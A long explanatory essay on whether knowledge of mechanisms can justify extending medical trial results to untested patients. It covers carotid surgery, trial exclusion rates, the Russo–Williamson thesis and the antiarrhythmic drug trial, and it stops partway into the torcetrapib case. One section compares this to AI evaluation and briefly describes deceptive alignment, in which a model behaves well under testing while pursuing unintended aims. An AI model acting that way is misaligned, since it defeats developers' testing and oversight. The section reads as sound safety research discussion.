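# Mechanistic reasoning versus trial evidence in medicine, and what it teaches about AI safety arguments

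## What is the problem of applying trial results to cases nobody tested?

Doctors have two broad ways to judge whether a treatment will help someone. In mechanistic reasoning, they predict the effect from what they know about the body. For example, if a drug relaxes blood vessels, blood pressure should fall. Trial evidence comes from giving the treatment to some people, withholding it from others, and comparing what happens in each group. Since the early 1990s, mainstream medicine has relied mostly on trials. But researchers can enrol only some people at some hospitals, and most of the patients who later receive the treatment were not in the trial. Doctors, statisticians and philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether knowing how a treatment works can justify expecting it to work in people nobody tested. AI developers now face a version of the same question, because they test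 a model on some inputs and then release it to handle others.

### What a randomised trial establishes

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a treatment or a comparison, often a placebo (a dummy treatment). Chance assignment is unrelated to patients' age, diet, severity of illness or factors nobody thought to measure. So in a large trial the two groups start out much alike, and statisticians can calculate how big the remaining accidental differences are likely to be. If the groups end up further apart than accident would plausibly explain, and the researchers otherwise cared for both in the same way, they can conclude that the treatment made the difference without knowing how it works. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, call a controlled trial a "black box" with respect to a treatment's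 inner workings.

Suppose patient $i$ would have outcome $Y_i(1)$ with the treatment and $Y_i(0)$ without it. The effect on that patient is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, which nobody observes in an ordinary trial because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. Researchers can estimate the average effect over the people enrolled by comparing the two groups, but that average may not describe any of them. Howick and colleagues imagine a trial in which half the participants recover completely and the other half get no benefit from the treatment. The average is 50% recovery, although no participant recovered by half.

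Researchers assign patients in a trial to groups at random, but they rarely pick those patients at random from everyone with the disease. Random sampling is often impractical, as *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) explains, so the people in a trial are not a representative sample of any particular population. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright concludes, as *Randomised trials in context* (2015) summarises, that a successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some of the people in it. The claim that it will help some people in another population needs further evidence.

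### The European Carotid Surgery Trial

The carotid arteries run up the neck and supply the brain. Fatty deposits can narrow one of them and cause a stroke. A surgeon can open the artery and remove the deposit, an operation called carotid endarterectomy. The operation sometimes causes a stroke or kills the patient, so anyone who has it accepts a risk now in exchange for a lower risk of stroke later.

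In the European Carotid Surgery Trial, investigators randomised patients with recent symptoms to surgery or non-surgical treatment. On average, surgery looked slightly harmful. Howick and colleagues put the increase in risk at about 0.5% and call it mortality, though the outcome combined major stroke and death. When the neurologist Peter Rothwell looked only at patients with severe narrowing of the carotid artery, surgery was clearly beneficial.

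Splitting a trial into subgroups often throws up flukes, so it matters that this pattern survived a bigger test. Researchers combined the European data with two North American trials and remeasured the European X-ray images by the method of the other two. *Analysis of pooled data from the randomised controlled trials of endarterectomy* (2003) covers 6,092 patients and gives the change in their five-year risk of ischaemic stroke (a stroke from a blocked vessel) on the side of the narrowed artery:

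| Narrowing of the artery | Patients | Reduction in risk with surgery, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 1,746 | −2.2 (an increase, of borderline significance) |
| 30–49% | 1,429 | 3.2 (not significant) |
| 50–69% | 1,549 | 4.6 |
| 70% or more, not nearly blocked | 1,095 | 16.0 |
| Nearly blocked | 262 | −1.7 (not significant) |

The benefit of surgery increases as the artery narrows, until the artery is almost closed. The effects of surgery did not differ between the three trials, so the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke. Weighting each row by its number of patients gives an average benefit of roughly 4 points, but that average depends on who enrolled. A clinic that saw only patients from the top two rows, in the same proportions, should expect a benefit of about 0.2 points, which is almost none, while one that saw only patients from the fourth row should expect 16.

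Waiting times mattered as well as severity, according to Rothwell (2006), *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*. The median delay between a patient's last symptoms and entry to the European trial was more than two months in the United Kingdom, but three weeks in Belgium and Holland. Surgery must take place before a stroke to prevent it, and the window is short. Treatment effects were very different in fast and slow centres. Surgeons' safety records also vary. The organisers of a separate American trial, in patients without symptoms, accepted only surgeons with excellent records and initially rejected 40% of applicants. In 46 reports on the same operation from the following five years, operative mortality was eight times higher than in that trial.

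Other discrepancies are harder to explain. *When randomization is not enough* (Omerovic, Råmunddal and colleagues, 2026) discusses two 2025 trials of beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, in people whose hearts still pumped fairly well after a heart attack. In one trial, with 8,505 patients in Spain and Italy, the drugs had no significant benefit. In the other, with 5,574 patients in Norway and Denmark, patients given the drugs had a 15% lower rate of a combined set of bad outcomes. Omerovic and colleagues think both results may be right for their own settings. They suggest that differences in genes, follow-up care and even the length of the winter could explain the gap, but admit that this is speculative. One modest effect could also lie behind both results, since the two teams counted different outcomes and their margins of error overlap.

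### How many patients trials leave out

He, Morales and Guthrie (2020), in *Exclusion rates in randomized controlled trials of treatments for physical conditions*, reviewed 50 studies that applied the entry criteria of real trials to ordinary patients with the disease. Across 305 trials and 31 conditions, the median trial would have excluded 77.1% of patients. The median was 96.0% for asthma, 83.0% for high blood pressure and 81.7% for type 2 diabetes, but only 34.9% for atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of heart rhythm. Almost a quarter of the trials would have excluded more than 90% of patients. The most common reasons for exclusion were age, other illnesses and other medicines, and newer trials did not exclude significantly fewer patients than older ones. Most of the studies applied only some of the entry criteria, which probably makes these figures too low. But the estimates least open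 to bias averaged 59.9%, so it is safer to say that trials would exclude well over half of patients than to say three quarters.

Aspirin is a recent example. *Eligibility of real-world patients for aspirin primary prevention trials in cardiovascular disease* (Holder, Morales and colleagues, 2026) checked the records of 570,211 people in England aged 40 or over, with no history of heart attack, stroke or related disease, against the entry criteria of 14 trials of aspirin for preventing a first such event. The median trial would have excluded 90.7% of them, and 24.0% were ineligible for all 14. Some of these exclusions arose because three trials were only for men and four only for people with diabetes, but the median trial would still have excluded 81.3% of the people who were the right age and sex for it. All 14 trials also excluded people prone to bleeding, which is aspirin's main harm, and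 Holder and colleagues conclude that many of the trials may overestimate aspirin's net benefit.

An exclusion rate measures how often doctors have to go beyond the evidence, but not how often they go wrong when they do. Howick and colleagues cite a case where they went badly wrong. Benoxaprofen proved effective in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed a significant number of elderly patients once doctors began prescribing it routinely. Trials can recruit more broadly, though. Rothwell mentions a trial of clot-dissolving treatment for heart attacks in which investigators recruited 90% of the patients who reached hospital within 12 hours with a definite diagnosis and no medical reason against the treatment.

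### Mechanisms and extrapolation

Extrapolation means inferring that a result found in one group or setting also holds in another that nobody studied. The study population is the people tested, and the target population is the people someone wants to draw a conclusion about. Howick and colleagues also count individuals and subgroups within a trial as targets, because the trial's average result may not hold for them either.

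If the same mechanism is at work in both populations, one might expect the treatment to have the same effect in both. A mechanism here means parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. This is close to a minimal definition that philosophers broadly adopted after many rival definitions appeared, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). Unlike some of those rivals, the minimal definition doesn't require a mechanism to work regularly or perform a function, so a process that runs only once or serves no purpose still counts.

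Mechanistic reasoning means inferring an intervention's effect from claimed knowledge of the mechanisms that link it to the outcome. Howick and colleagues illustrate it with antiarrhythmic drugs, which doctors gave to people who had had heart attacks. The gut absorbs the drug, the blood carries it to the heart, and the drug steadies the heart's electrical activity and suppresses extra beats. Fewer extra beats should mean fewer sudden deaths, but when researchers finally ran a large trial, more patients died on the drugs than on placebo. Doctors were treating the extra beats as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, as cholesterol level often stands in for death. Rothwell warns that surrogates are often misleading, even when earlier studies had shown that they correlate with the real outcome.

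Evidence of mechanism is broader than mechanistic reasoning. It includes any evidence that a mechanism exists or has certain features, whatever method produced it. Biopsies, animal experiments and even randomised trials can all provide it. A doctor can have excellent evidence of one mechanism and still predict badly from it, because another mechanism has the opposite effect.

Mechanistic reasoning has low standing in large part because of evidence-based medicine, a movement that took shape in the early 1990s and asked doctors to base their decisions on systematic research instead of authority or physiological theory. Its proponents rank evidence by how well the method behind it guards against error. Systematic reviews of randomised trials usually come top, followed by single trials, then studies in which researchers observe patients without assigning treatments, then case reports, with expert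 opinion and reasoning from physiology at the bottom. Critics cite the Russo–Williamson thesis that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both a correlation and a mechanism that explains it, and some have developed schemes for grading evidence about mechanisms in its own right.

Evidence-based medicine and its critics are closer on extrapolation than one would expect. Howick and colleagues point out that leading proponents of evidence-based medicine tell doctors to use their understanding of disease processes when judging whether a trial applies to a particular patient. Two of those proponents, Gordon Guyatt and Paul Glasziou, give the example of a trial that excluded everyone over 60. The treatment will probably work for someone of 61, whose body differs little from a 60-year-old's, but may not work for someone of 90. This judgment relies on knowing something about how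 the treatment acts in 90-year-olds, and a doctor who knew enough about that would not need the trial. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle.

### Answers that do not rely on mechanisms

There are other ways to cross the gap, and each works only some of the time.

- Doctors can use simple induction, and assume that a result carries over. Benoxaprofen is one counterexample. Another is a nutrition programme in Tamil Nadu, India, where severe malnutrition among young children fell by a third or more. A similar project in Bangladesh had little or no effect: men did the shopping there, mothers-in-law ran many of the households, and food meant for mothers and children often went to the rest of the family. In any case, nobody assumes that what works in mice works in people, so even induction needs some judgement about which populations are alike.
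- They can run a trial on the single patient who needs the answer, who then alternates between treatment and comparison in random order. Study and target are the same person. This suits stable, chronic conditions and is useless for a stroke or an operation.
- Researchers can run pragmatic trials, with few entry restrictions and ordinary conditions of care. These leave out fewer people but still produce an average, and Rothwell notes that mixing many kinds of patient and hospital can make it harder to apply that average to any one clinic. Even in large pragmatic trials, participating centres commonly recruit fewer than 10% of the patients who might be eligible.
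- Statisticians can reweight a trial's results to match the make-up of the target, much as with the carotid table above. *Transporting* (2025) separates generalizability, which concerns the wider population that a sample came from, from transportability, which concerns a partly or completely different one. The method depends on having measured the characteristics that change the effect, and it cannot conjure up data on a kind of patient whom nobody enrolled.
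- An experienced doctor can use clinical judgement. Howick and colleagues accept that doctors always need it to allow for a patient's values and circumstances, but doubt that expertise by itself, with no appeal to studies, is evidence that a treatment will work.
- A health service can roll a treatment out gradually and watch what happens. Omerovic and colleagues favour a version that keeps the randomisation, and cite a Swedish study in which researchers test treatment policies inside a national patient registry, with the change of policy coming in stages. This tests the target population directly. The price is that the earliest patients bear whatever goes wrong, and rare or slow harms may surface only after everyone has the treatment.

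### The same gap in AI

A language model accepts any text as input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are $10^{50}$ possible inputs that are just ten tokens long. In behavioural evaluation, developers check the model's outputs on a finite set of chosen inputs, and people then use the model on others. A good test score, like a good trial result, therefore may not hold for untested cases. Another worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under training and testing while pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to it.

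Some researchers hope to use internal evidence to predict how a model will behave on untested inputs. This evidence comes not from the model's outputs but from its weights, the numbers learned in training, and its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. If researchers knew which internal computation produces the good behaviour on tested inputs, and could show that the same computation will run on untested ones, they would have a reason to expect good behaviour there too.

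To look inside a model, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations, such as whether a statement in the input is false. They can also look for a circuit, a set of components that they claim carries out a particular computation. To test such a claim, they can disable a component and see what changes (ablation), or alter the activations to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction (steering). A developer could then use the findings in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barez and colleagues hope these methods will catch failures that behavioural tests miss, but think it unclear whether current methods are good enough. They also caution against inferring too much from the presence of information inside a network. If a probe shows that a model's activations distinguish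 true statements from false ones, researchers do not yet know what the model does with that distinction.

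## Does proving that a treatment works require evidence of a mechanism?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed what others now call the Russo–Williamson thesis. As Williamson (2019) restates it in *Establishing Causal Claims in Medicine*, to establish that one thing causes another in medicine, researchers normally need to establish both that the two are correlated in the right way and that there is a mechanism by which one leads to the other and which can account for the correlation. Proponents of evidence-based medicine disagree, because they think good trials can prove that a treatment works even when its mechanism is unknown. Much of the debate since 2007 has been about what the thesis means, and the best-known counterexamples count against only some readings of it.

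### What researchers would have to establish

Suppose $A$ is a treatment, $B$ is an outcome and $C$ is the set of potential confounders, which are factors linked to both. Age is a confounder if older patients are less likely to get the treatment and more likely to die. $A$ and $B$ are correlated in the right way if they still depend on each other statistically once researchers hold the confounders fixed:

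$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid C)$$

This has to be true of the whole population the researchers sampled, not only of the people in the sample.

Researchers have established a claim, in Williamson's sense, when they can treat it as evidence for judging further claims. They must be confident that it is true and that later findings won't overturn it. Doctors can have good reason to adopt a measure as a precaution before anyone has established that it works, if the measure is cheap or doing nothing is dangerous.

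The word "normally" allows for exceptions. For example, failing to treat a patient can cause a blood clot, even though no physical process starts from a treatment that never happened.

In the 2007 paper, Russo and Williamson wrote that scientists need "the mutual support of mechanisms and dependencies". Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, found this wording ambiguous in three ways: it was unclear whether "mechanistic evidence" meant a certain type of evidence or evidence about mechanisms, which mechanisms researchers need evidence of, and how much evidence they need. Illari supported two weaker versions of the thesis and rejected the stronger ones. In *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (2013), Clarke, Gillies and colleagues, including Russo, Williamson and Illari, wrote that researchers need evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, but that one study can provide both, without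 separate trials for the correlation and laboratory work for the mechanism.

Williamson adds that researchers have to show that a mechanism exists, but don't have to know how it works. This makes the thesis's requirement much easier to meet.

### Why a correlation might not be enough

The main argument for the thesis starts from the fact that two things can be correlated for many reasons. The table gives the most important alternatives to "$A$ causes $B$" from Williamson's list, and the precautions that trials usually take against them.

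| Alternative explanation | What happens | Usual precaution in a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse causation | $B$ causes $A$ | Researchers decide who gets $A$ |
| Confounding | Some other factor is linked to both | Assign patients at random |
| Performance bias | Staff treat the $A$ group differently in other ways | Don't tell staff or patients who is in which group |
| Detection bias | Researchers measure $B$ differently in the two groups | Don't tell the people who measure $B$ either |
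| Chance | The groups differ by accident | Enrol more patients and repeat the trial |
| Fishing | Researchers measure so many outcomes that one differs by luck | Name the main outcome in advance |
| Trends over time | $A$ and $B$ both increase for unrelated reasons | Follow both groups over the same period |

If $A$ causes $B$, some mechanism leads from $A$ to $B$ and accounts for the correlation. If one of the other explanations fully accounts for the correlation, there is no such mechanism. Williamson therefore concludes that to show that $A$ causes $B$, researchers must establish both the correlation and the existence of the mechanism. Knowledge of the body helps them exclude the other explanations. It can suggest which factors might be confounders, which way the causation runs, and whether a treatment is likely to change how staff behave.

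The argument shows that correlation alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the additional evidence has to be about the body. Researchers can take every precaution in the right-hand column without knowing how the treatment works. Clarke and colleagues reply that real trials fall short of this ideal. Randomisation is likely to remove every accidental difference between the groups only as the number of patients approaches infinity, and patients who can tell which treatment they are getting may respond to that knowledge. They think a trial is rarely big enough and good enough to establish a causal claim by itself.

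Williamson illustrates the argument with mobile phones. The largest study of phones and cancer found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study confirmed it. But the evidence for a mechanism was weak, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which assesses possible causes of cancer, did not consider the causal claim established. This example doesn't separate the two camps, though, because both studies were observational, and people who trust only randomised trials would not have accepted the claim either. A randomised trial with a positive result that almost nobody believes would be a better test.

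### A randomised trial of prayer

In 2001 Leonard Leibovici published a tongue-in-cheek trial of prayer for patients who had already recovered or died. The 3,393 patients had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996. In July 2000 he randomly divided them into two groups, and someone said a short prayer for the recovery of one group. Death rates were similar, but the group that received the prayer had shorter hospital stays and fevers. If prayer did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 100 for the stays and one time in 25 for the fevers.

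Williamson argues that evidence-based medicine has no good way to reject this result, because its proponents rank trials above any consideration of mechanisms. A supporter of the thesis can point out that well-confirmed science rules out any process by which a prayer in 2000 could shorten a fever in 1995, so we can't infer that the prayer was the cause, however well Leibovici ran the trial. Williamson says the same about positive trials of homeopathy and about precognition studies such as Daryl Bem's in 2011, in which people's responses seemed to depend on events that had not yet happened. A Bayesian could instead start with a very low probability that prayer can change the past, so that one trial hardly raises it. Williamson objects that this starting probability is subjective, but judging how firmly current science rules out a mechanism isn't obviously more objective.

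Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, thinks doctors can dismiss Leibovici's trial of retroactive prayer because of flaws in the trial itself. It is unclear whether Leibovici chose length of stay and fever as outcomes in advance. The median stays differed by only one day, and biases too small to notice can produce a difference that small. If prayer can't change the past, unbiased trials won't keep showing that it does, but if they did, doctors ought to become less confident that it is impossible.

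Repeating the trial would probably settle the matter, as Howick says. But almost everyone disbelieves the result without a repeat, because of what they know about causes and time. Howick accepts that such knowledge may help rule out implausible hypotheses and denies only that it is necessary. So the example supports the limited claim that strong evidence against any possible mechanism can outweigh a positive trial. It doesn't show that doctors need positive evidence of a mechanism before they accept an ordinary drug.

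### Aspirin, anaesthesia and the missing mechanism

Howick concludes that doctors often treat high-quality trials as sufficient evidence that a treatment works, and that they are right to. People took aspirin for pain for a century before researchers identified how it works. Howick adds that in 2011 researchers still did not understand general anaesthesia well, and could not say with any certainty how deep brain stimulation suppresses tremors in people with advanced Parkinson's disease. Trials have also overturned mechanistic arguments, as with the antiarrhythmic drugs. The philosopher Alex John London later used drugs with unknown mechanisms to defend opaque AI systems.

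Williamson doubts that aspirin and general anaesthesia show that trials are enough, because doctors had arguably established that both work before anyone tested them in a systematic comparison. That may be correct, since a doctor can see without a placebo group that a patient has slept through an operation. But the doctors didn't know the mechanisms either, so this doesn't support requiring a known mechanism.

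Williamson's better answer is that the thesis never required the details. Clinical studies can establish that some mechanism exists, by elimination:

1. Enough independent, high-quality studies agree, and the effect they find is large enough to exclude bias, confounding and chance.
2. Other evidence rules out fishing, trends over time and correlations that are true by definition.
3. Nothing else that scientists know suggests that a mechanism is impossible.
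4. The only explanations left are that $A$ causes $B$ or that $B$ causes $A$, and either way some mechanism must link them.
5. If $A$ came first, $A$ is the cause.

Aspirin is not a counterexample on this reading, because good evidence that it relieves pain is also good evidence that it works through some mechanism.

Howick had already seen a version of this reply in correspondence with Williamson, and suspected that it was circular. If researchers infer a mechanism from the fact that the treatment works, they can't then cite the mechanism as a reason to think that it works. The five steps aren't strictly circular, because the researchers infer the mechanism by excluding alternatives to causation. But once they have excluded every alternative, they could conclude that the treatment works without mentioning a mechanism. In cases like this the thesis requires only good trials and no strong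 evidence against a mechanism, which most proponents of evidence-based medicine could accept.

Williamson thinks such cases are very rare, and finds hardly any among IARC's evaluations. One possible example is the finding that mists from strong inorganic acids cause cancer. But IARC assesses suspected causes of cancer, and researchers can't ethically assign people to breathe acid mist. Its evaluations are therefore weak evidence of how often drug trials alone are good enough to settle the question.

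### Semmelweis, Snow and the black box

In the 1840s the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that childbed fever, an infection after birth, was much more common in one ward of a Vienna hospital than in another. Medical students worked only in the worse ward, and Semmelweis concluded that their dirty hands were to blame. When they disinfected their hands, the difference in deaths between the wards shrank. In London, John Snow went from door to door and connected cholera with the water supply. Germ theory was still decades away, and many doctors rejected both conclusions because they saw no plausible way for disease to travel by hand or by water. They already believed in another mechanism, the spread of disease through bad air.

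Broadbent (2011), in *Inferring causation in epidemiology*, uses these cases to defend what he calls the black box stance, the view that researchers can infer the causes of disease from careful comparisons without worrying about mechanisms. Semmelweis and Snow were both wrong about how the diseases spread. Semmelweis, for example, thought that decaying animal matter got into the blood. Modern epidemiologists still find the two men's conclusions well supported, so the support can't have come from their theories of how the diseases spread.

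Russo and Williamson cite Semmelweis in support of their view, because doctors accepted his claim about hands only after germ theory explained it. Broadbent asks whether they meant to describe how doctors judge evidence or to advise how doctors should judge it. If they were describing, the case shows only what Semmelweis's colleagues did, and those colleagues may have been unreasonable. If they were advising, people today would be right to dismiss Semmelweis if nobody had discovered germs, however much evidence for disinfection had accumulated. Howick similarly complains that many mothers and babies would have lived if hospitals had acted on the comparison alone.

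The 2019 restatement avoids the startling consequence. If enough good studies had shown that disinfection works, they would also have established that some mechanism exists. Because disinfecting hands is cheap, hospitals could have adopted it as a precaution in the meantime. Both replies work only because the thesis no longer requires anyone to identify the mechanism.

Broadbent gives two more arguments against requiring evidence of a mechanism. First, the requirement leads to a regress. A mechanism is itself a chain of causes, so researchers would have to find a smaller mechanism behind each link, then another behind each link of that one. They would either reach a link with no mechanism behind it or never finish, and either way they could never know that anything causes anything. Second, a correct mechanism can distract people from a more useful cause. Doctors understood how acid damages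 the stomach lining and causes ulcers, but this didn't lead them to *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium behind the excess acid in many patients. They were slow to believe in it because they thought no bacterium could survive in the stomach.

Yet Broadbent thinks that "smoking causes lung cancer" means, in part, that some mechanism links the two, and people can know that a mechanism exists without knowing what it is. This is close to Williamson's 2019 position, but in Broadbent's account researchers first establish causation and then infer that there is a mechanism, while in Williamson's the existence of a mechanism is part of the case for causation.

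### Smoking and lung cancer

Smoking is a harder case than aspirin because researchers couldn't randomly assign people to smoke for decades. They had to rely on observation, so confounding was a serious possibility. Some people might have inherited both a tendency to smoke and a tendency to get lung cancer. The Royal College of Physicians, a British professional body, considered this in a 1962 report and concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. It suggested educational campaigns and restrictions on smoking in public places.

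The philosopher Donald Gillies has argued that Richard Doll and Richard Peto were justified in claiming in 1976 that they had established that smoking causes lung cancer, although nobody had confirmed the mechanism. A mechanism was plausible because cigarette smoke contains many chemicals, regular smokers draw them into their lungs, and experiments had shown that some chemicals cause cancer. Gillies therefore proposes a weaker version of the thesis, in which researchers must establish the correlation but the mechanism need only be plausible. A mechanism is plausible if general background knowledge supports it, even if nobody has tested it directly.

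Supporters of the original thesis could reply that nobody had established the claim by 1976 and that the early warnings were precautions. This is less convincing than it was for handwashing, because restricting smoking would have been expensive, and embarrassing for the government, if smoking had turned out to be harmless. They could instead reply that the studies of smokers had already shown that some mechanism must exist. That is more defensible, but it brings back the worry that requiring evidence of a mechanism adds nothing to what such studies already establish.

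Gillies's version has its own problem. If "smoking causes cancer" implies that a mechanism exists, it seems odd to call the causal claim established and the existence of a mechanism merely plausible. The oddity disappears if the reasoning has two steps. Researchers need a plausible mechanism and strong evidence of correlation to establish the cause, and once they have established it, they can infer that a mechanism exists. This fits the history of smoking well, and it keeps the modest requirement that background knowledge make a causal link believable where researchers can't randomise.

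### When knowledge of a mechanism replaces a trial

A still weaker version of the thesis is that researchers need at least one of the two kinds of evidence, and either can be enough. Mechanisms would then matter mainly for understanding why a treatment works. This version fits the case of aspirin, but it also implies that evidence of a mechanism can sometimes prove that a treatment works without a trial.

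Howick has doubts about mechanistic reasoning, but thinks it can sometimes show that a treatment works. A large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland in the neck, can press on the windpipe and make it hard to breathe. Researchers already had strong evidence that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Since a smaller goitre blocks less air, radiotherapy should also improve breathing. Researchers tested this anyway in a trial published in 2008, and patients did breathe better. Howick questions whether the trial was ethical when the result was so predictable. But clinical studies had already covered the shrinkage and the side effects, so reasoning was needed only for the short step from a smaller goitre to easier breathing, and most drugs require more guesswork than that.

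Williamson discusses a case with more at stake, the treatment of newborn babies whose lungs are too immature to put enough oxygen into their blood. A machine can add the oxygen outside the body, a treatment called ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation). Observational studies suggested that ECMO raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood in detail how it worked. Researchers still carried out at least five randomised trials, and babies in the control groups died. In the first trial, researchers assigned one baby to the control group and, after that baby died, assigned no more. Williamson agrees with the philosopher John Worrall that the trials were unnecessary.

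It is hard to say how much of the case for ECMO rested on the mechanism and how much on the size of the effect. Some proponents of evidence-based medicine, including Paul Glasziou, also accept that doctors may not need a randomised trial when an effect is very large.

Evidence of a mechanism clearly made the difference in IARC's assessment of aristolochic acid, a substance in some Chinese herbs. In 2002 IARC had evidence that the herbs cause cancer, but only limited evidence in humans about the acid itself. Some years later there was little new evidence from people, but much more about how the acid acts in the body, and IARC concluded that it causes cancer. This case supports the thesis better than the prayer trial does, because positive evidence of a mechanism supplied the support that was missing. But the acid is a poison that nobody could test in a randomised trial, so the case doesn't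 show that a treatment with good trials behind it also needs evidence of a mechanism.

### How separate are the two kinds of evidence?

Some critics object to the way Russo and Williamson divide evidence. Researchers who already know a mechanism can bring that knowledge to a new trial as a separate consideration. But to discover a mechanism, they have to intervene on its parts and see what changes, and the results of such experiments are correlations too.

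Fiorentino and Dammann (2015), in *Evidence, Illness, and Causation*, reach a similar point from epidemiology. Nobody can observe causation directly, inside the body or outside it. They divide evidence of mechanism into evidence that certain parts exist and how they are arranged, evidence of associations between those parts, and direct evidence of what the parts do. Structure alone is seldom enough in medicine. James Watson and Francis Crick correctly inferred from the structure of DNA how it might copy itself, but in 1953 they called the idea speculative. Most claims about mechanisms in the health sciences also depend on associations, such as a link between a drug and a protein's level. Fiorentino and Dammann think that trial evidence and evidence of mechanism together are often enough to support a causal claim, but that researchers don't always need both.

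Williamson has since developed the thesis into a general theory of causal enquiry called evidential pluralism, which can accommodate much of this. It distinguishes association studies, in which researchers measure the suspected cause and effect together, from mechanistic studies, in which they look for particular features of the mechanism between them. An association study can support both the claim that the two are correlated and the claim that a mechanism links them. A correlation between two steps inside the body is therefore compatible with the theory, because it can be evidence about the mechanism between the treatment and the outcome. Under the practical proposal for medicine, known as EBM+, reviewers would grade evidence of mechanism explicitly and consider it alongside trials.

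### Proving an effect and extending it

Most of this dispute is about whether a treatment works in the people researchers studied. That question is easily confused with whether the treatment will work in other people. Randomisation can't settle the second question, so the case for using evidence of a mechanism is much stronger there.

Critics of the thesis largely accept this. Broadbent denies that researchers must know a mechanism to infer a cause, but he says that how widely they can generalise seems to depend on how well they understand the mechanism. In his example, people who know how paracetamol relieves pain can tell which differences between patients matter, and so whether it will work in a wide range of circumstances. Williamson goes further and holds that results can be extrapolated only where the mechanisms are similar. IARC concluded that benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in soot and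 tobacco smoke, causes cancer in humans, even though no human study had measured both exposure to it and cancer. It based this on evidence that the chemical causes cancer in animals by a mechanism that humans share. IARC did not draw the same conclusion about d-limonene, which causes cancer in male rats, because a protein involved in the damage is found only in male rats.

The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust such judgements. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson doubt that doctors usually know enough about mechanisms to extrapolate safely. Extrapolation can also succeed without a known mechanism, as it did with aspirin. Doctors gave aspirin to a huge variety of people for a century and learned from experience whom it helped. They have no such experience with a new drug tested only in a narrow group.

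## How often have treatments with plausible mechanisms failed?

How far doctors should trust predictions from mechanisms depends partly on how often such predictions have come true. Critics of mechanistic reasoning usually cite a few famous failures, in which a treatment had much the effect inside the body that its supporters expected but harmed patients. These cases are worth studying in detail because people overlooked something different in each, but they are too few to show how common such failures are. Estimating that requires larger surveys of medical practices and drug programmes.

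### Antiarrhythmic drugs after a heart attack

After a heart attack, the heart's main pumping chambers often produce extra, early beats. In several large American studies, patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, even after researchers allowed for how well the heart pumped. Maloney (1989) explains in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that these studies led to the idea that suppressing the beats would save lives. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed them by blocking the channels that let sodium into heart cells. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both for dangerous rhythms and for some milder ones with symptoms, but doctors also prescribed them widely for extra beats that seemed harmless. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other in April 1989.

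The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the idea in people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Investigators first gave patients one of three drugs (the third was moricizine) to see whether it suppressed their extra beats. The drug worked in 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989, and only these patients, who had responded as the mechanism predicted, went on to the randomised comparison with placebo.

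In April 1989, the investigators stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide after an independent safety board reviewed the interim results. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives their first figures, and NEJM Clinician (1991) summarises the final ones. Later accounts often mix the two sets of figures.

| | First count, 1989 | Final count, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths on encainide or flecainide | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 63 of 755 (8.3%) |
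| Deaths on placebo | 22 of 725 (3.0%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
| Average follow-up | 10 months | 10 months |

By the final count, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 people who took them for ten months. Individual doctors would have struggled to notice this, because some of these patients were going to die anyway. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm problems were about equally common in the two groups, so doctors had little else to warn them. The investigators tested moricizine further in a second trial and stopped that early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that more patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug, and that a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

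In 1991 the investigators still didn't know why the drugs killed people. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) gives what is now a common explanation. Flecainide also slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In muscle that is short of blood, a slow and uneven signal can circle back and set off the same tissue again, which can start a fatal rhythm. Most of the patients had entered the trial within a month of their heart attack, and about a third of those on the drugs had received no treatment to reopen a blocked artery. The explanation is plausible, but it is also mechanistic reasoning after the fact. Maloney adds that beta-blockers do help such patients live longer, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats. If so, suppressing the beats was neither necessary nor sufficient to save lives.

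Doctors then extrapolated from CAST itself. The trial covered only people who had had heart attacks, but for more than three decades doctors have largely avoided flecainide in people with almost any structural heart disease. Karakasis and colleagues think this goes too far. In one study of people with an irregular heartbeat and stable coronary disease, 9.1% of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19.3% of similar patients on another class of drugs. But doctors had chosen who got which drug, and in a different study patients with obstructed arteries did much worse on drugs of flecainide's type. Karakasis and colleagues ask for new trials and do not recommend a change in practice.

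### Torcetrapib and "good" cholesterol

Cholesterol travels through the blood in particles. LDL particles deposit it in artery walls. People with more cholesterol in their HDL particles tend to have fewer heart attacks, so doctors came to call HDL cholesterol "good". A protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL and similar particles. A drug that blocked CETP should therefore raise HDL cholesterol, lower LDL cholesterol and prevent heart attacks.

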